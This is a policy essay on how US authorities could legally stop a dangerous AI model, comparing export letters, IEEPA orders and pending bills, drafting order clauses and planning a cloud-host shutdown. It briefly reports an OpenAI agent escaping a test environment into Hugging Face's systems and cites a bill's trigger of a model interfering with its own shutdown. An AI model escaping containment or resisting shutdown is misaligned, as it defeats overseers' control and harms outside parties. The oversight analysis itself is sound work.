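The exemption is a serious problem for any stop order. The other two matter less if the president declares a new emergency and signs an order that takes effect at once, because that would do most of what the letter did. The Harvard essay assessed IEEPA as a substitute basis for Lutnick's directive against an American company, and its ranking could easily be reversed for a foreign one.

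| | "Is informed" letter | Stop order under IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Commerce Department | President, then the departments that receive delegated powers |
| What must come first | A finding of risk under the export rules | A declared emergency over a threat with a substantial foreign source |
| Required foreign link | An export, or a release to a foreign person | A foreign interest in the property |
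| Service to Americans | Stops only if the company can't separate users | The order can prohibit it where a foreign interest exists |
| Who must obey | The company that receives the letter | Anyone under US jurisdiction whom the order covers, including a cloud host |
| Publicity | Confidential | Public declaration and a report to Congress |
| Main legal weakness | Remote use may not be an export | The informational-materials exemption |

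Operator B is in roughly Anthropic's position, an American company with customers worldwide, and a letter would probably be the faster tool against it. Controlling transfers of the weights is the part of export law that fits a model best. The letter would also forbid new transfers to the affiliate abroad, but it would not retrieve the copy the affiliate already has.

IEEPA works better against Operator A, because a stop order can end the service for everybody. An export letter to the American cloud host could block the weights from leaving the country, but it would not cut off American customers using the model on servers in Virginia, who are not receiving an export under any theory. Neither power does much about Operator C, although a letter would at least cover any foreign engineers it employs.

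Anthropic thought the letter was wrong but obeyed it the same evening. This shows that a large American company preparing a stock offering will switch off a model when a cabinet secretary threatens prosecution. It is much weaker evidence that a foreign operator with no American executives to prosecute would do the same.

### Approval without a licensing law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers could show the government a powerful new model up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early access. One clause rules out using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The president had earlier withdrawn a more ambitious draft, according to the Hoover Institution.

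Some critics distrusted the arrangement from the start. On June 8, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argued that the order depended on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Lutnick sent his letter four days later, which showed every other developer what might happen to a company that declined a request.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress quotes a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for the wider release. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick similarly wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Officials don't usually give such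 approval under a voluntary program.

Groups with different politics have complained that this amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and the liberal Center for American Progress agrees. The Center worries in particular that, without public rules, an administration could favor its own party by naming that party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other party's. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it from the public. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders couldn't determine, including which models the framework covered.

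When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward, he replied that developers now knew about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose maker stayed outside the June order's process. He also told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". That view has some merit, because officials can adapt an informal arrangement in an afternoon, and the June dispute produced a fix in under three weeks.

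Five Democratic senators argued in an August 3 letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), that the informality does more harm than good. They said customers who can lose a model overnight will avoid depending on American suppliers, and many will turn to cheap Chinese ones. As evidence, they cited a Chinese lab on a US export blacklist whose share price roughly doubled after the June 12 suspension. One company's share price is weak evidence of what hospitals or banks will buy. The senators also asked what standard triggers a restriction, which laws the government relies on, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. An IEEPA order would need decent answers to all three questions, because a judge is likely to ask them in the first week.

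### A stop power written by Congress

Amodei had proposed a law of this kind before the letter arrived, in an essay published earlier in June that Rozenshtein quotes. He argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated this position on the night of the shutdown. The company has an obvious interest in rules that would have made the June letter harder to send, but officials could also use the power it requested against its own products.

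Rozenshtein reached a similar view from outside. He wrote that if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to supply meaningful standards and a defined process. The strongest reason for a new statute is probably that the existing laws fit the problem poorly. Export control depends on a foreign recipient and IEEPA on a foreign interest, but a model that can shut down a hospital is equally dangerous whoever owns it. A statute written for dangerous models could apply based on the danger alone.

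Two bills introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, would create such a power. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Built with more than $100 million of compute, from a company earning at least $500 million a year from the technology |
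| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident that has already occurred |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Duration | 45 days for a provisional order, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No fixed limit |
| Review inside the government | Hearing on request, with a decision within 30 days; the secretary bears the burden of proof | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision within five days; silence counts as refusal |
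| Review in court | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain serious crimes without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. "Imminent" means present or impending.

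The model in the hospital and power-grid example could meet that standard, because officials could plausibly connect their test results to 50 serious injuries. Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning if the danger left no time for it. The order would bind the operator on delivery. Foreign ownership would be irrelevant, so an order could finally cover Operator C.

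The order would also cover the operator's affiliates, modified versions of the model, and anyone who knowingly helps keep it running. A cloud host that ignored the order could therefore face penalties. But section 8, unlike IEEPA, does not protect people who break a contract in order to obey.

The Kill Switch Act would probably not help in the example, because nothing has happened yet. Its trigger is an actual incident outside structured testing, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Even after a real break-in, the company and the government could disagree about whether the incident qualifies. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment that month and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform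 for sharing AI models. OpenAI could claim that this began as structured testing, and the government would reply that a controlled test doesn't end in someone else's network. The bill's requirement to maintain a working shutdown mechanism in advance may be more useful, since any stop order is easier to obey if the mechanism already exists.

Probably neither bill would have supported the June letter. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, no secretary could honestly find an impending catastrophe. A secretary who accepted Sacks's account might, but would have had to put the reasons in writing and give Anthropic the evidence at a hearing within weeks.

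The FRONTIER Act would also largely end the debate between export letters and IEEPA. Section 8 would be the only means for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a covered developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An IEEPA stop order on that ground would become unenforceable, even against Operator A. A president could still give a different reason, such as espionage, though the developer could ask a court whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the motive. The act also wouldn't cover a developer whose models all fell below the 10^26 threshold, even though a model trained with less compute can still be good at breaking into hospital networks. Trahan's office describes a power to raise the threshold by rule but mentions none to lower it.

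Other proposals focus on the period before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers of the most powerful systems to submit them to Energy Department testing or face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill would also set up testing before deployment. That September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), citing Reuters. Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders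 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

None of this is close to becoming law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in September and a president still opposed to regulation. The pending bills expire with the current Congress in early January 2027. Members of the next Congress have shown more interest in AI rules, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, expects that any bill could face a veto. President Trump would have to sign a bill giving up a power that his administration has already used without new legislation.

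## Writing the declaration, the findings and the definitions

Congress is unlikely to pass a new power to stop AI models soon, so government lawyers in the hospital and power-grid example would probably adapt an existing IEEPA order. The best recent one to adapt is the White House order of August 26, 2026 on grid equipment, numbered 14421 in the Federal Register and 14420 on the White House's page. It deals with already installed technology that people depend on, and a popular AI model is in roughly the same position.

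President Trump signed an earlier, similar order in May 2020, but it achieved little. The Energy Department issued only one prohibition under it, published the following January. President Biden then suspended the order, and the department revoked the prohibition, as the law firm White & Case recounts in *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment* (2026).

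### What carries over from the grid order

| Part of the grid order | What it does | Use in a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Declares the foreign supply of grid equipment a threat | Keep the form and replace the threat |
| Prohibition | Bans acquiring, importing, transferring or installing foreign-produced equipment in which a foreigner has an interest | Keep the foreign-interest wording, drop "foreign-produced", and add running and hosting |
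| Secretary's determination | Limits the ban to transactions that the energy secretary finds too risky | Remove; the president makes the determination in the order |
| Installed equipment | Lets the secretary order its isolation, disconnection or removal | Keep, but make it apply from hour 0 |
| Mitigation | Lets the secretary approve a banned deal on conditions | Keep, as the operator's way back |
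| Existing contracts | Overrides earlier contracts, licenses and permits | Keep word for word |
| Evasion | Bans evading the order, attempting to violate it, or conspiring to | Keep word for word |
| Reports | Hands the recurring and final reports to the secretary | Keep, and write the president's first report as well |

The prohibition needs the most rewriting. It covers only transactions that begin after the date of the order, and the operator signed its hosting contract long before hour 0. A government lawyer could argue that every new question from a user is a new transaction, but a cloud host shouldn't have to decide whether that's right on the first evening. The 2019 communications-technology order has better wording because it also covers pending transactions.

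The grid order also reaches only "foreign-produced" equipment, meaning articles not manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States. This definition makes sense for an electrical transformer but produces strange results for an AI model. A French company that trained its model on rented servers in Virginia could say the model was American-made. An order with this definition would also exclude models that Operators B and C trained in the United States, even if a hostile intelligence service used them every day.

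A further filter requires a link to a "Covered Foreign Entity", which is essentially a country under a US arms embargo or anyone the energy secretary has found to be acting against American interests. A stop order doesn't need this filter because it names one model rather than sorting suppliers by country.

The law firm Wiley points out in *Trump Issues IEEPA Executive Order Addressing Risks of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment* (2026) that the new order extends to software, digital services and remote-access capabilities, which the 2020 order did not mention. Those words are worth keeping because they describe a model that people use over the internet much better than "equipment" does, although in the grid order they cover only things associated with grid hardware.

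The grid order is slow because the energy secretary must coordinate with the White House budget director and consult four other named officials before finding that a transaction poses an undue risk. In a stop order, the president should personally make the required determination, citing the test results, and a secretary should have the power to relax the ban afterwards. Delays by the secretary would then affect only exceptions to the ban, which would still be harmful, and not the shutdown itself.

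The grid order's clause on installed equipment comes closest to a power to switch something off. Before ordering a disconnection, the secretary must consider safety, the availability of replacements and the continuity of essential service, and may phase in compliance. An AI model can also be doing essential work, perhaps in the same hospitals it could help someone attack. But officials should weigh these factors before the president signs, and handle the hard cases through licenses. If the order required that analysis between signing and disconnection, the operator could demand to see it before complying.

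The grid order also contains a cross-reference error that is easy to make in a hurry. Section 3 lets the secretary direct "the timing and manner of the cessation" of transactions prohibited under section 1, but section 1 contains only the emergency finding. The prohibitions are in section 2. A court would probably overlook the error, especially since the same sentence gives the secretary all the president's IEEPA powers. But a cloud host's lawyer might still ask for clarification in the first hour, and the model would keep running while officials wrote a reply.

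The reports clause also leaves a gap. It delegates the job of sending Congress the later reports, but the president must still send the first one. This need not take long, since President Obama's report on a cyber order in December 2016 has the same date as the order.

### A new emergency or an existing one

A president could skip the declaration by relying on an emergency already in force. The obvious candidate is the national emergency over malicious cyber activities, which President Biden used as the basis for part of his AI order. President Obama declared it in Executive Order 13694, *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2015), and President Trump renewed it for a year in March 2026 in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

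The order partly fits this case. It covers activities that harm computers supporting critical infrastructure, and hospitals and power companies are in the sectors it protects. It applies to conduct "reasonably likely to result in" a significant threat, so the Treasury doesn't have to wait for the worst outcome. It also covers anyone who provides technological support, goods or services for such activities, and the 2015 text doesn't require the supplier to have known about them. If foreign hackers were already attacking hospitals with Operator A's model, the Treasury could plausibly name Operator A as their supplier.

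But Executive Order 13694 requires "cyber-enabled activities" whose purpose or effect is a listed harm. Offering a dangerous model to the public is an awkward match for that, since nobody in the example has launched an attack. The order also freezes the property of the people the Treasury names, rather than banning a model as a stop order would.

Reuse would not work against an American operator. In June 2025, President Trump narrowed the order's main provisions from "any person" to "any foreign person" (White House, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2025). This probably changed little in practice, since the Congressional Research Service (2025) found no case of the government using the cyber sanctions against a domestic person. The order can still be used against Operator B's affiliate abroad, but not against Operators B and C themselves.

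The president could amend the order to fix this. President Obama extended it in 2016 to cover interference with democratic processes, and President Biden took further steps under it in January 2025. But an amendment needs the president's signature, as a new declaration does, and must come with a report to Congress, so reusing the old order saves very little time if it has to be changed. The main benefit of reuse is that the president avoids the embarrassment of announcing an emergency over AI.

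A new declaration is also legally safer, because section 1701(b) of the U.S. Code's IEEPA chapter does not let an old declaration cover a new threat. If the president relies on the old emergency and a judge decides that the danger is new, the order has no legal basis, whereas an unnecessary new declaration does no harm. I therefore expect careful drafters to choose a new declaration for all three operators, and to keep Executive Order 13694 as a second basis for action against Operator A if evidence of real intrusions turns up.

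In any case, they should borrow one of its clauses, in which President Obama found that warning the targets first would defeat the purpose of a freeze because people can move funds instantaneously. The same reasoning applies to model weights, which an operator can copy to another country in hours. The finding matters most for Operators B and C, which are American companies and can claim a constitutional right to notice.

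### Evidence of a foreign source

The evidence for a foreign source differs between the operators. The finding also has to match what the order does. For example, a copy of the weights in another country is a poor reason to shut down a service in Virginia.

Operator A is itself the foreign source. The president can cite the company's registration abroad, its control over the weights, its refusal to withdraw the model, and the test results. Section 1701 doesn't require the company to be hostile. A well-meaning Canadian operator that won't withdraw a dangerous model is still a source outside the United States, and stopping its service deals with the threat directly.

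Operator B's finding has to rest on foreign users, with the affiliate's copy as support. The finding would be weakest if it said only that foreigners can open accounts, because nearly every internet company has foreign users and the same reasoning would make nearly every domestic danger count as foreign. Citing President Trump's June 2025 order would help establish who might want the model. That order named China as the most persistent cyber threat to American infrastructure networks and also listed Russia, Iran and North Korea. Account records would be much better evidence if they showed people abroad using the model to look for weaknesses in American hospital networks.

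A judge might ask how much of the danger would remain if Operator B cut off its foreign customers. If nearly all of it would remain, the foreign part of the danger was never substantial. Operator B could also make this argument itself by blocking foreign accounts on the morning of the lawsuit. The government would then need to show that attackers abroad can get around the block, or that the affiliate could start serving them from its own copy. It is therefore useful to mention the affiliate's copy in the finding, even though the copy mainly justifies a ban on sending that affiliate more weights or compute.

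Operator C has no foreign customers and keeps no copy of the model abroad, which leaves two possible foreign links. Foreign hackers might be using the model through stolen American accounts, in which case the evidence would be login records and the hackers' other known infrastructure. Or somebody might have stolen the weights and taken them abroad. Shutting down Operator C's data center in the United States wouldn't stop a foreign gang from running a stolen copy, so the theft case, though it sounds stronger, would aim the order at the wrong target. The shutdown might even deprive American hospitals of a tool for finding their own weaknesses.

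If neither has happened, the president cannot honestly make a finding about Operator C. Even with a valid finding, the order would still need a foreign interest in Operator C's property, and there is none.

### Defining the designated model

The government already has an official category for dangerous models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created the "covered frontier model" and required the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen calls that definition the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out.

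A stop order shouldn't reuse the category. The threshold is also secret, and the government shares it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy may be tolerable in a voluntary program, but it is a serious defect in an order that can send a cloud executive to prison for willfully hosting a prohibited file.

The definition has to cover renamed copies, fine-tuned copies (trained further on a small set of examples) and distilled copies (trained on the original's answers), without covering unrelated models. There are three obvious ways to write it.

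| Case | File hash | Lineage | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy with a new name | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it, after testing |
| Fine-tuned copy | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if the ability survives |
| Distilled copy | Misses it | Catches it only if lineage includes training on answers | Catches it if the ability carried over |
| Unrelated model with the same ability | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Catches it |
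| Unrelated model without the ability | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |

A file hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Identical files have the same hash even if their names differ, so a host can search its storage for a match without understanding AI. But changing a single number in the weights, saving them in another format or encrypting them produces a completely different hash, so an operator could escape a definition based on hashes in minutes.

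At hour 0, officials may have tested the model only through its public service, in which case they have no file and so no hash to list. The order should therefore also identify the model by its product name and by the accounts and internet addresses that serve it, since a cloud host can act on those details immediately. Officials can add hashes once they have used IEEPA's information powers to get them from the host or the operator.

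Lineage means descent from the original weights. It best matches what the order is meant to stop, because fine-tuning, compressing or merging the weights always produces a descendant. Descent is hard to prove, though, because the operator has the training records and a host sees only a large file a customer has uploaded. The president's power to demand records helps with Operators B and C but much less with Operator A, whose records may be abroad.

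The drafters also have to choose which model to trace descent from. An order that covered only "Fable 5 and its derivatives" could have left Fable 5's twin, Mythos 5, running. But if the operator built its model on weights that anyone can download, a definition covering everything descended from those weights could take in thousands of harmless models. The order should list the particular sets of weights that have the dangerous ability and trace descent only from them.

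Distilled models are the hardest to cover with a definition based on lineage, because they contain none of the original weights. A definition that covered every model trained on any of the designated model's answers would be far too broad, because people post those answers online and other companies train on them. The definition has to require that the developer was trying to imitate the designated model. Even then, it could cover a small model that writes polite emails but can't break into computer systems.

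A definition by capability would cover any model that can break into a realistic copy of a hospital network, say in one attempt out of ten. This is the closest of the three definitions to the actual danger. But somebody has to test each model, and the score depends on how well the testers prompt it and which tools they give it. A host cannot test every customer's model by midnight. The definition would also turn an order about one model into a rule for the whole industry, including companies that officials have never spoken to. A definition set at the level of Fable 5's exploit demonstration would also have banned Claude Haiku 4.5 and every other model that matched that demonstration.

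The most workable definition uses each test for a different purpose. The host uses names, addresses and hashes to identify what to switch off at hour 0. Lineage determines which altered copies the order covers, and a capability test lets the secretary release any that have lost the dangerous ability. Distilled copies should be banned only after the secretary has tested them, found the dangerous ability and published their names. This delays the ban, but distilling a model also takes time, and a host would otherwise have no way of knowing that a customer's file was a distilled copy.

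The ban on evasion covers some of what the definition misses. An operator that fine-tunes the model at hour 2 and relaunches it under a new name is plainly evading the order, so the definition doesn't have to anticipate every trick.

### Draft wording

These clauses are illustrations that no government has issued. Each version of the finding includes only the sentence for its own operator, and only if the evidence supports that sentence.

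**Finding.** "Testing completed on [date] showed that [model] can break into the networks of hospitals and power companies with little human help. I find that its continued operation is an unusual and extraordinary threat to the national security and economy of the United States, and that this threat comes in substantial part from abroad. I also find that the transactions that keep the model running pose this threat, both individually and together. I declare a national emergency to deal with this threat."

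- **Operator A:** "A company organized in [country] controls the model and on [date] refused to withdraw it."
- **Operator B:** "Persons in [countries] have used the model to search for weaknesses in American networks, and an affiliate in [country] holds a copy that could serve them."
- **Operator C:** "Persons in [country] have used the model through stolen American accounts to search for weaknesses in American networks."

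**Notice.** "Because a holder of the weights can send them abroad within hours, advance notice would defeat these measures, and none is necessary."

**Designated model.** "'Designated model' means:

1. the model that [operator] offers as [name] through the accounts and addresses in the annex, under any name, and each set of weights that the annex lists;
2. any model that a person makes by altering those weights, including by further training, compression or merging, unless the Secretary finds that it lacks the ability described in the finding; and
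3. any model that a person trains to imitate the designated model, once the Secretary finds that it has that ability and publishes its name.

A model is not a designated model merely because it has similar abilities or because its training data happened to include the designated model's answers.

**Weights.** "'Weights' means the numbers learned in training that make up a model, in any file format, whether or not encrypted."

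## Prohibiting the supply of compute

To stop the designated model, the order has to define it and also cut off something it needs. Compute is the best candidate, because a model in service uses it constantly and many operators rent it from another company.

### Which supplier could stop the model fastest

A user's question travels over the internet to the operator's public address. Software there passes it to a server whose chips hold the model's weights in memory and generate the answer piece by piece. A popular model runs as many identical copies on thousands of chips, often in several data centers, and each copy answers many users at once. At that scale some chips are always failing, so somebody has to keep replacing them.

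| Supplier | What it provides | Effect of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Servers, storage and the network between them | The model can go offline within minutes |
| Internet carrier | The route between users and servers | Users lose the model quickly, but it keeps running and the operator can find another route |
| Chip maintenance company | Repairs, spare parts and software updates | The service gets slower over weeks or months |
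| Electricity company | Power | Everything in the building stops, unless backup generators start |

The order should instruct the cloud host, which can switch off one customer's servers from a control panel without affecting others in the same building. But a host that has invested in the operator, as Amazon has in Anthropic, may be slow to comply, because taking the model offline could reduce the value of its investment as well as its hosting revenue. The order should therefore set deadlines as well as a prohibition.

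### The ban on cloud services to Russia

The government has already used IEEPA to make American companies stop supplying cloud services. President Biden's Executive Order 14071 of April 2022 barred Americans from supplying Russia with any category of services the Treasury later named. On June 12, 2024, OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* added IT consultancy and design, as well as support and cloud-based services for business management software and for design and manufacturing software.

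The ban covers "sale, or supply, directly or indirectly" from the United States, or by an American anywhere, to anyone located in Russia. In its guidance, OFAC (2024) counts software used over the internet as a cloud-based service, and most people use AI models over the internet.

A stop order could borrow OFAC's wording on direct and indirect supply, but two other features of the ban would make the order ineffective. OFAC gave companies three months before the ban took effect at 12:01 a.m. on September 12, 2024. The ban also depends on where the customer is, so a similar clause aimed at Operator A's home country might miss an account that a reseller in Texas had opened for Operator A. The stop order should instead depend on what the compute is used for, regardless of who holds the account.

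OFAC also excluded services to American-owned companies in Russia, services for winding down certain businesses, and services for software that Commerce had approved. Commerce issued matching export controls on the software, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Officials could divide the work similarly against a dangerous model, using an IEEPA order to stop its hosting and an export letter to keep its weights in the country.

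The determination is good support for an order against Operator A, because in both cases an American company supplies a cloud service to a foreign customer. It is much weaker support against Operator B, whose hosting contract is between two American companies.

### The unfinished rule on identifying cloud customers

Two earlier orders used IEEPA to find out who was renting American servers. On January 19, 2021, the day before leaving office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities.

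President Biden added to this in Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI. His report to Congress, printed with The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes extra requirements to keep records and report on foreigners who use American servers, including to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The requirements also covered foreign resellers. Biden gave the commerce secretary all the president's IEEPA powers to carry them out.

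On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The rule would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs. According to the National Law Review, it would also have let Commerce prohibit or restrict access to American cloud servers. That power is fairly close to what a stop order needs.

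i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, criticized the rule, arguing that a host can't reliably identify its foreign customers without collecting information from every customer, including Americans. It also complained that the rule had no safe harbor, meaning steps a company could follow to be protected from penalties.

Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and the rule appears to have stalled. President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the AI reporting, but he left his own 2021 order in place. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the government as processing the comments and records no final rule or other later step. So apparently no cloud company ever had to check a customer's identity under either order.

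At hour 0, the stop order can list the operator's accounts. A day later, the operator could have opened a new account with a second American host under another company's name. The president can demand records under IEEPA, but officials first have to know which host to ask.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, might help a little. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

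### The Remote Access Security Act

The House tried to fix a related problem in export law, which doesn't clearly cover chips that a foreigner uses over the internet. The sponsors of a similar Senate bill said it was needed because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 doesn't explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

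The gap may be large. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the research institute IAPS, estimates that the compute China reportedly rents would increase its total access to advanced AI compute by about 60%. Closing the gap would disrupt American cloud companies. They have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

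The House passed its bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate has a narrower version.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access it covers | Any foreign person's | That of governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with Hong Kong and Macau included |
| Kind of service | Any network connection, including a cloud service | Rented servers and similar basic infrastructure |
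| Canadian Operator A using controlled chips in Virginia | Covered, if the commerce secretary finds a serious risk | Not covered |
| Operator B's own use of the same chips | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the House bill, Commerce could therefore cut off Operator A without an emergency declaration. IAPS thinks the Senate bill is too narrow because a company could avoid the control by training a model on a managed platform, where the host runs much of the software. The House text also appears to cover software used over the internet, which would give Commerce clear authority over foreigners' use of American AI models.

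Neither bill is law. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where the Senate version had been since December 2025. The House sponsor, Mike Lawler, also offered the text as an amendment to a larger bill. As of mid-November, the legislation had passed only the House (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). It will expire in early January unless the Senate acts.

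A stop order doesn't depend on the bill, because IEEPA doesn't require an export. Operator A's lawyers could still argue that Congress wouldn't be writing a new law if existing law covered rented compute. That argument is weak because the House was amending export law, and OFAC had banned cloud services under IEEPA 19 months earlier.

### Who would have to stop supplying the three operators

Operator A loses its American servers immediately. The host is an American company and Operator A is foreign, so the hosting contract itself involves the foreign interest that IEEPA requires.

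Operator A could then ask the same host for servers in Frankfurt. OFAC usually treats an American company's foreign branch as part of the company, but not a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary, and a German subsidiary may well own the Frankfurt data center. The clause should therefore prohibit the American parent from supplying compute through any company it controls. The order would not cover a host with no American parent, and Operator A may move to one.

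Both parties to Operator B's hosting contract are American companies, so the drafters have to find a foreign interest elsewhere. The best place to look is probably the contracts with foreign customers. Each copy of the model answers many users at once, so the same chips may be serving a bank in Toronto and a school in Ohio. The government can argue that the bank has an interest in the use of those chips, and that the host can't cut off one user without the other.

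But Operator B could defeat this argument by blocking its foreign accounts, or by moving them to separate servers and leaving American customers on the rest. Cloud companies already have a reason to consider this sort of separation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several data centers to assess whether to put customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries on separate compute.

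If Operator B did separate its customers, the clause would still stop the foreign service, but it would be hard to apply to the American one. A foreign lender's claim on Operator B's hosting contract might bring the American service under the clause, at least until an American bank refinanced the loan.

Operator C buys no outside compute, so there is no compute supplier for the clause to bind. It buys electricity, spare parts and an internet connection, but adding those suppliers to the order wouldn't help if they are American too, because their contracts would involve no foreign interest.

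### The first day at the cloud host

The illustrative timetable below assumes a well-prepared host with a complete list of the operator's accounts. Every step would take longer at a host that had never practiced.

| Time | What the host does |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 to 0:15 | Matches the accounts and addresses in the order to its own records |
| 0:15 to 0:30 | Locks the operator's administrator logins and blocks large transfers out of storage |
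| 0:30 to hour 1 | Turns off automatic restarts, then disconnects users from the model |
| Hours 1 to 4 | Stops the servers running the model in every data center, including backups |
| Hours 4 to 12 | Looks for copies in other customers' accounts and in any model-rental service of its own |
| Hours 12 to 24 | Restores the operator's unrelated services, saves the logs and reports to the Treasury |

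The sequence of the shutdown steps matters more than their exact times. If the host disconnects users first, the operator will notice within seconds and can start copying the weights abroad while its logins still work. Cloud software also often replaces a server automatically when it stops unexpectedly, so the model could come back a few minutes after an engineer shut it down.

A host can find the servers running the model more easily if it offers a managed platform, because its own software loads the model and its records probably show which servers are running it. A host that only rents out servers can see that a customer's chips are busy, but not what they are calculating.

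It then has to rely on outside clues. It can follow traffic from the model's public address to the servers that answer, and search unencrypted storage for files that match the hashes in the order. It can also look at how the chips are used, since training tends to keep a large block of them busy for days, with heavy traffic among them, while a public service's load rises and falls with its users' waking hours. None of these clues reliably distinguishes the designated model from another model that the operator offers through the same address.

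The operator knows which servers are running the model. If the host can't tell whether a server is running it, the order should require the host to stop that server and restart it only when the operator shows that it is doing something else. The order needs to state this rule explicitly because the rule will sometimes shut down harmless work, and IEEPA protects the host only when it complies with the order or relies on it in good faith.

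Cutting off compute can shut down more than the model. The operator's other models may run on the same servers, and its login and billing systems may depend on the same accounts. Other companies will have built products on the model, perhaps including the scheduling software at some of the hospitals the order is meant to protect. Licenses can give these customers time for an orderly shutdown. The host should save the operator's records of misuse before shutting anything down, because they may show who was already planning an attack.

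A ban on all compute would stop the operator from repairing the model and testing the fix, so the secretary should be able to license a few servers with no connection to the public.

### Moving to another host

The obvious objection is that the operators will run the model on someone else's servers. Companies already use foreign data centers to get around American controls. Tang describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, has rented Chinese customers computing power on chips in Southeast Asia. Operators A and B each have an affiliate abroad that already holds the weights, so they would need only a host willing to run the model.

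The Commerce Department's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will supply significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data center that later switches to serving such companies also needs a license. Those already serving them have 90 days to get one or face "future export restrictions".

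The rule would give a host in Malaysia a strong reason to refuse a Chinese Operator A, but no reason to refuse a Canadian one. It also applies only above a threshold, which Morrison Foerster puts at 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A public service with millions of users would probably need more than that, but one or two eight-chip servers can run many large models for a handful of people.

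The objection therefore holds for a determined attacker with access to the weights. A foreign intelligence service that has a copy, or a contact at the affiliate, needs very little compute and won't lose much time. Moving the model abroad could also make such an attacker harder to watch, because American officials can demand records from a host in Virginia but usually not from one overseas.

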